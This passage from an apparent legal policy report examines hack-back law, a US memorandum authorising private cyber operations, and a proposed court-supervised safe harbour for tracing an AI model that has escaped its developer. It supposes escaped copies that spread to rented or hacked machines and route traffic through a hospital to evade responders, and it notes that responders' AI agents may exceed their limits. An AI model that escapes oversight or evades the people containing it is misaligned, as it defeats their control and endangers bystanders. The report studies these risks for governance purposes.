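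The memorandum does not address whether a company could be liable for damaging an innocent party's system during an approved operation. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* concludes that immunity will probably require an act of Congress. Shah and Harding want Congress to give participating companies blanket protection at first and reconsider it after a year. That would make companies easier to recruit, but a business whose server they damaged might have nobody to sue unless Congress also made the government pay.

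Approval from the U.S. government would not protect the companies abroad either. English courts have refused Bahrain immunity from a lawsuit by two dissidents who allege that it infected their laptops in Britain with spyware. If a government can be sued for this, its contractor probably can be too, and the contractor's employees could be arrested when they travel.

### When a company becomes the government's agent

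The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, restricts the government and its agents but not private people acting on their own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered the government's encouragement, endorsement and participation in deciding whether private railways were acting for it. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, asks whether the police instigated, encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the private person intended to help them.

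A court can therefore admit evidence that a private hacker obtained illegally. In *United States v. Jarrett* (2003), an anonymous hacker broke into a Virginia man's computer, found child abuse images and told the police. Before that, an FBI agent had thanked the hacker for his help in an earlier case and said he was available if the hacker had more information. The appeals court still held that the hacker was not a government agent during the search. The result could well have been different if the hacker had asked first and the FBI had told him to go ahead.

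Companies in the new programme would almost certainly be government agents, because the memorandum puts their operations under federal control. That control gives them their best defence to a hacking charge, but it also subjects them to the Fourth Amendment. The Amendment will rarely restrict them abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that it did not protect the homes in Mexico of a Mexican citizen who had no voluntary connection to the US.

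In the Ohio example, if the FBI asked the developer to log in to the rented server with the password from its logs, the login would be a government search and would normally need a warrant. Without one, a court might exclude the evidence from a human thief's trial. If the developer logged in entirely on its own initiative, prosecutors could probably use what it found, but they could also charge the developer with hacking.

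### Would the programme reach the running case?

The programme may target only a "foreign group" that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, US persons or US interests. An American model that escaped by itself isn't obviously foreign or a group, and it can't commit a crime. The government could argue that two copies working together are a group and that the one abroad is foreign, but this would be a very broad reading of a memorandum about criminal organisations.

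A foreign gang that stole the weights would qualify, but a thief working alone might not. Officials following the memorandum would assume that a foreign group is separate from any government, but they must first establish that the group exists. The assumption therefore would not help investigators who don't know whether a human is involved.

The Ohio server would be a poor target even if a foreign gang was renting it. It is in the US and belongs to a US company, so a participating company that entered it by mistake would have to stop and report. A deliberate operation would first need whatever authorization US law requires. That would normally be a search warrant, and the police could serve it on the hosting company instead.

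The memorandum protects the Dutch household less, because its explicit duty to stop mentions only US persons and systems as examples. The directors must still make sure that operations target only the criminal group and respect US international obligations. In *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how the directors will handle equipment that criminals share with legitimate users, which the memorandum does not address. Entering the router would also still be a crime in the Netherlands. Dutch police would probably help if the FBI asked.

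The programme could help most in the search for the second copy, in the country that doesn't cooperate. If a foreign gang was running that copy, the developer could give its logs to a participating company, which could then propose an operation. The directors would need to be careful with such a proposal, because the developer knows the model best but may also want to delete evidence of its own mistakes.

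### If there is nobody to deter

Supporters expect hack-back to discourage attackers by raising their costs. Kerr doubted this, because attackers can hide their location. If a model escaped on its own, there would be no attacker to discourage, though fear of lawsuits might still influence its developer. The case for breaking in would then depend on finding and stopping the escaped copy.

Breaking into systems to pursue a rogue AI would put innocent people at greater risk than pursuing human hackers does. In 2012 Baker pointed to evidence that some hackers had started using their own machines, so a victim need not assume that an intermediary computer belonged to someone innocent. Unless a person gave it hardware, an escaped model would have to run on rented, borrowed or hacked computers. The case Baker found hardest, in which the computer belongs to an innocent third party, would then become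 the normal one.

Attribution would also change, because a victim of ordinary hacking wants to know who is responsible, while the responder here mainly needs to know where the model is running and whether it is the right one. An exact match with the developer's file would identify the model. Without a match, the responder might delete a model that a customer was using lawfully. An escaped copy might also exploit the responders' methods. The agents on Tencent's cloud seem to have read a report about themselves within days. A copy that learned that responders disable suspicious machines could route its traffic through a hospital.

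The danger of escalation would be somewhat lower, since no government would be directing the copy. But the country hosting the server could still treat a break-in as an American attack. The copy might also react to a failed attempt by spreading to more machines.

The need for speed is a stronger argument for hack-back against software than against people, because a copy of an AI might be able to move before two officials have agreed on an operation. Responders would be tempted to use their own AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that such agents are more likely to exceed government-approved limits, and to do so faster than people can supervise them. A company that hurriedly sent hacking agents into other people's systems could cause the same kind of incident it was trying to stop.

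Hugging Face could have responded to the attack on it by hacking back, following the agents into the outside accounts they were using and perhaps, eventually, into OpenAI's systems. But its own records already contained an OpenAI hostname, and OpenAI could shut the models down, so contacting OpenAI was a better option than hacking back.

If an escaped copy is running on a rented server, the hosting company can shut it off. Supporters of break-ins have a stronger argument that nobody can shut off a copy on hacked devices such as home routers, which no hosting company controls and whose owners may be hard to find. The FBI can clean up these devices under a warrant, but it took weeks to get one in the Exchange case, and a private company with the right tools might be ready sooner.

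## What would a safe harbour for tracing an escaped model have to contain?

Congress could create a safe harbour for some investigative steps without legalising hack-back in general. A safe harbour protects specified conduct from prosecution or lawsuits if stated conditions are met. Several governments have adopted or proposed one for security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's systems so that the owners can fix them. These rules would give little protection to someone tracing an escaped model, because tracing a model is different from looking for flaws.

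### Existing protection for researchers

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher's only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make the type of device or service being studied safer. A developer that logs in to the rented server in Ohio to find its model isn't looking for a flaw in the server, so the policy probably wouldn't cover it.

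The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. The digital rights group EFF objected in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy leaves researchers open to lawsuits and to state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal Act. Ohio has its own offence of using a computer without consent, so a county prosecutor could charge a responder whom the Justice Department had declined to prosecute.

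Many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow their rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers make this promise to independent researchers who test their models, and also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. But a company can waive only its own claims, and *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025) notes that researchers remain exposed to legal action from anyone who has not made such a promise. In the running case, the developer could promise not to sue a researcher who found its weights and kept a copy as evidence, but it could not make that promise on behalf of the hosting company or the Dutch household.

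Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 took effect on 3 April 2026 (Cruz Santos, 2026, *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*). Under it, researchers who enter a system without permission can avoid punishment if they are looking for vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and report what they find. They must not seek economic advantage, disrupt the system or copy data without authorization, and they must delete any data obtained within 10 days of the flaw being fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*). A developer trying to recover a valuable model has an obvious economic motive. The duty to delete could also destroy evidence that a court would need.

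The UK has only a proposal. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the version officials described privately in May 2026 would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 people, would qualify, and they would have to do the work personally. Entering an attacker's server would remain a crime.

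Some British researchers rely on informal assurances. One told The Record that they had raised concerns with a senior police officer after accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. The officer may well be right, but the assurance would not stop a lawsuit or bind the prosecutor.

### What would trigger the rule

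No country described so far has a safe harbour written for tracing an escaped model, so the rule below is new. It draws on existing laws and proposals, but the choices between them are this report's suggestions, as are any thresholds and time limits without a named source.

The most useful precedent is a draft statute by two legal scholars in *Broken* (Matwyshyn and Pell, 2019). It would replace the main offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and add a procedure for taking down "epidemic malware". A company or the government would apply to a federal judge with a written plan. A senior official at the Department of Homeland Security would first have to certify the threat, and an independent technical adviser would have to approve the plan.

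Their definition of epidemic malware would not cover most escaped models. It requires that the software's primary function is to impair several computers without their owners' consent and to control them for crime or to spread further. A general-purpose model's primary function is something else, such as writing code. A rule for escaped models could instead have two conditions:

- A model is running on or through a computer that somebody or something obtained by breaking in or by using another person's password or payment details.
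- No identified person or company is operating the model.

These conditions concern the computer and the model, so nobody would have to decide whether a human had committed a crime. The Ohio server meets the first condition because of the stolen card, and the Dutch router meets it because of the break-in. The conditions do not cover a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home or a thief who runs stolen weights on hardware he bought, but police can investigate the thief with an ordinary warrant.

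Congress would also have to choose how much evidence to require. If it required proof that the model had escaped, responders would usually be too late, because the proof is on the disk they want to examine. But a company could invent an escape to look into a competitor's server if suspicion alone were enough. Congress could require more evidence for more intrusive steps. Sworn logs showing a large unexplained transfer might be enough to freeze a disk. To read the disk, responders would have to show a fair probability of finding the model, as for a search warrant, and support it with evidence from outside the developer, such as the hosting company's payment records.

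### Who may act, and what the protection covers

Protection under Portugal's law depends mainly on what a researcher did, while under the British proposal it also depends on who the researcher is. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the British government, told The Record that relying on professional roles or certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Her objection is convincing for steps such as reading public pages, where a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for logging in to a stranger's server, where an unskilled responder could destroy evidence or crash other customers' programs. For logins of that kind, a judge could check the responder's qualifications and then name it in an order.

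The safe harbour should name a responder other than the developer. This could be an independent expert who examines the server, as in a trade secret seizure. The developer could still supply its logs, a hash of the weights and staff to answer questions.

The rule must also specify whether responders may use AI agents. According to The Record, the British proposals did not address this. The rule could let an agent analyse copies of the evidence on the responder's own computers but require a person to approve every command sent to a third-party system. This would slow the work but reduce the risk that the responder's agent itself breaks into a system.

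The next choice is whether the safe harbour should be a defence or a permission. Matwyshyn and Pell propose a defence for security researchers, who would have to prove at trial, among other things, that they took the care their profession expects. It would excuse harm they caused knowingly but not harm they intended. It would not cover a separate offence of using someone else's login, so it would not help a responder who used the password in the developer's logs (step 5).

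A permission would suit responders better, because they need to know whether an action is lawful before they take it. It should apply under federal and state law and block lawsuits against responders who follow the rules, much as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does for monitoring. It could cover all seven steps, with stricter approval for steps 5 to 7.

### Who approves, and how fast

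Matwyshyn and Pell set no deadline for the judge, but speed could matter a great deal when a model has escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system escapes and before it has built backup infrastructure. He also suggests that more severe responses should need approval at higher levels.

In Ohio, a senior police officer could order the hosting company to preserve the disk, but a judge would have to approve any login, traffic monitoring or deletion beforehand. A judge on call could have six hours to decide. If lives were in danger, police could act first and apply for approval within 48 hours, as they already can in some cases when they record addressing data. Japan's procedure for neutralising computers has a similar exception when there is no time to get approval.

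The requirement for a technical adviser would be hard to meet within six hours. Matwyshyn and Pell propose that courts keep a list of independent advisers, whom applicants would pay through the courts. For an escaped model, some advisers would need to be on call and already know how to examine AI systems. The safe harbour could require a senior official's certification only for operations on many machines, such as a clean-up of hacked routers, where a mistake would affect more people.

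### Notice and bystanders' data

The judge should normally require investigators to notify a machine's owner before they enter it. A hosting company could then do the work itself, and a household could consent or unplug its router. Notice could wait if it would probably alert the escaped copy or a human thief. Matwyshyn and Pell would require applicants to plan how to notify everyone they could reasonably expect to affect. The court papers would become public after the operation, though a judge could delay publication by up to 30 days at a time.

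Applicants would also have to explain in their plan how they would protect personal information. A rule for tracing models could go further and limit responders to data about the escaped copy's activity. If they had to record traffic that mixed the copy's activity with other data, such as a family's browsing, someone outside the investigation team could remove the irrelevant parts before the team saw it. Responders would have to delete what they did not need, and the developer could not train its models on any of the data. Congress would also have to decide whether police may use evidence of unrelated crimes found during a trace. Allowing this would help solve some crimes but would give police a reason to look for escaped models where there probably weren't any.

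### Evidence, damage and expiry

Responders need to preserve the copy before anyone deletes it, as the FBI did with the web shells in the Exchange operation. A rented server is often a virtual machine, which the hosting company can pause while saving the contents of its memory. Those contents may show what the model was doing, and switching the machine off would erase them. Anyone with enough hardware could run the weights, so a court should keep them offline, as it does with disks in a trade secret seizure, and let the developer confirm that they match its model without taking the only copy.

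A safe harbour would also need a rule for who pays when an operation damages a third party's property. Matwyshyn and Pell would require private applicants, but not the government, to propose a bond to cover such damage. A bond large enough to protect a hosting company could exclude nonprofits, and a household whose router the FBI broke would have no bond to claim against. The owner of the escaped model could instead pay for any damage from an approved operation, whoever carried it out. If nobody knew whose model it was, the government would pay. This follows the reasoning of *Vincent*, in which the shipowner had to pay for damage to the dock even though its crew had acted reasonably.

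Matwyshyn and Pell would also require a public annual report on how many applications judges had granted, how long each operation took, and how many computers were harmed, whether or not the harm was expected. They recommend an expiry date so that Congress has to review how the law has worked. An expiry date can leave companies unsure whether the protection will still exist next month, as repeated short renewals of the 2015 information-sharing law have shown. A five-year term would help, especially if orders issued before the expiry date stayed valid.

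### What loss-of-control research proposes

Researchers who study how to respond to a loss of control have written more about what to do than about who may lawfully do it. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should prepare automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents and increasingly severe measures for an AI that resists control. He says preparing the severe measures requires "national security-level authorization frameworks" but does not draft one. His mildest category covers targeted action up to the level of a single facility, which would be enough for the Ohio server. The next category includes shutting down regions of a cloud company's network, which would affect thousands of innocent customers and go well beyond the rule proposed here.

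Gruetzemacher also discusses ideas from Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, for AI tools that would hunt a rogue AI. One of these, "digital vermin", would spread quickly through computers and compete with the rogue AI for resources. Releasing such a program would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act unless each computer's owner or the law permitted it. The program might also fit Matwyshyn and Pell's definition of epidemic malware better than the escaped model does.

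In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) set out measures governments could use to stop dangerous AI development, including tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres. They suggest autonomous replication as one capability that could trigger a required response. Chip records might help police find a copy running on private hardware. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its deployment would be much more invasive, if it were possible at all.

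Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring organisation, independent of AI developers, that works mainly from public sources. It would work with government AI safety institutes to get non-public data, and cloud companies would share data with independent monitors under formal arrangements. Charitable funding could pay for it now. It could look for signs of an escape without any new legal power, but it would depend on companies' willingness to share their records.

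### Three designs on the running case

Congress could adopt only part of the rule, or give the work to a public body instead. The three designs compared here are also original to this report. The first protects only passive tracing. The second lets a judge quickly authorise named responders to work under police direction. The third creates a public body that can demand records and enter systems.

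| Step | Passive tracing only | Court order for named responders | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the developer's logs | Developer may do this already | Developer must supply them when it applies | Body can demand them |
| 2. Read public pages | Lawful already | Lawful already | Lawful already |
| 3. Get hosting records | Company may share them without risking a lawsuit | Company must provide them | Company must provide them, even before anyone suspects a particular server |
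| 4. Use a marker | Lawful if it reports only an address | May collect more if the judge agrees | May collect more with a warrant |
| 5. Log in to the server | Only with valid consent | Lawful within the order | Lawful with a warrant |
| 6. Watch the router | Only with valid consent | Lawful if the router is in the US | Lawful with a warrant if the router is in the US |
| 7. Copy or delete the weights | Hosting company may do this on its own hardware | Lawful if the judge approves each action | Lawful with a warrant that covers each action |

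A safe harbour limited to passive tracing would mainly remove doubts, since much of this tracing is already lawful in the US. The hosting company could check its storage for the developer's hash, confirm a match and share the payment records without worrying about a lawsuit. It could then cancel the rental, pause the server and preserve the disk. This would probably be enough in Ohio if the company cooperated, but the company could still refuse. The developer also couldn't trace the model past the router unless the household agreed to help. The main danger is false reports by competitors, so the company should check for a match or a stolen card before releasing any names.

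A court order for named responders would be more useful if the hosting company refused to help or the copy had spread to hacked devices in the US. Working under police direction would strengthen the responders' claim to the exceptions in hacking and wiretap law for official investigations. But Congress would have to amend the wiretap exception for computer trespassers, which covers only intrusions by a "person". The responders would also be government agents, so the order would have to meet the constitutional requirements for a search warrant.

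The judge would usually hear only from the applicant and might approve the deletion of a lawful customer's model. The copy could also move to another server while the responders were examining the first. A warrant must describe the place to be searched, so the judge would have to add new servers one at a time. A judge and a police supervisor would therefore need to stay available throughout the operation.

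**A public body.** The closest precedent for investigating without a suspected crime is the law on fire investigations. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. Later visits to find the cause need an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. Investigators who return to gather evidence of arson need an ordinary criminal warrant. A body that investigates escaped models could follow the same stages, though Congress would have to amend the Stored Communications Act to let it demand a customer's files with an administrative warrant.

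On 19 October 2026 the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations and consultation with industry are due to follow.

The public body's greatest advantage would be its ability to find a copy nobody had reported. It could ask hosting companies which customers had used stolen cards to rent AI chips, and compare the answers. But such broad requests would also collect information about lawful customers, and the resulting database would attract hackers and other government agencies. The body would take time to set up and would compete with AI companies for staff. If it also approved models for release, it might be reluctant to discover that one of them had escaped.

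A sensible compromise would let the body demand records but require it to go to court each time it wanted to enter a system. Investigators would need the records to find a careful copy, but often wouldn't need to enter the server it was running on afterwards.

### Secrecy, surveillance and borders

A developer investigating its own model has an incentive to hide what it finds. Keeping its staff out of the server would stop them from deleting evidence there, but the developer would still control the first evidence, including the hash and the logs. It might supply an incomplete record, or it might never apply for an order because applying means admitting that its model may have escaped. Victims and hosting companies should therefore be able to apply too, and the judge should be able to order the developer to produce its original logs.

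To make developers more willing to come forward, Congress could bar plaintiffs from using a developer's application as evidence against it in a lawsuit for damages. US law already protects the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in this way. Victims would lose a useful document, but they could still use the underlying logs, and without this protection the developer might never write the application.

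Civil liberties groups could object that "rogue AI" is vague enough to justify searching almost any computer that runs a model. The trigger proposed above reduces this risk by requiring that the computer was obtained by hacking or fraud and that the model has no known operator. Matwyshyn and Pell faced a similar risk that copyright owners would try to use their malware procedure against file-sharing, so they excluded intellectual property theft and required that the malware act without the computer owner's consent.

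If someone had altered the weights so that no hash matched, investigators would have to recognise the model by its behaviour. They might then search the server of an ordinary customer whose software behaved similarly. Congress could also widen the trigger later. Annual reports and an expiry date would make this easier to notice but would not prevent it.

A safe harbour also does not bind other countries. Portugal's law would not protect a Portuguese researcher from prosecution in the US for entering the Ohio server, and a US order would not protect an American responder who entered the Dutch router. The rule should therefore require responders to stop and pass their evidence to the police once they learn a machine is abroad. Countries with similar rules could agree in advance to consider each other's named responders, so that Dutch authorities could quickly authorise the same security firm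 under Dutch law. This would help with the router but not with the second copy, which is in a country that does not cooperate with US investigators.
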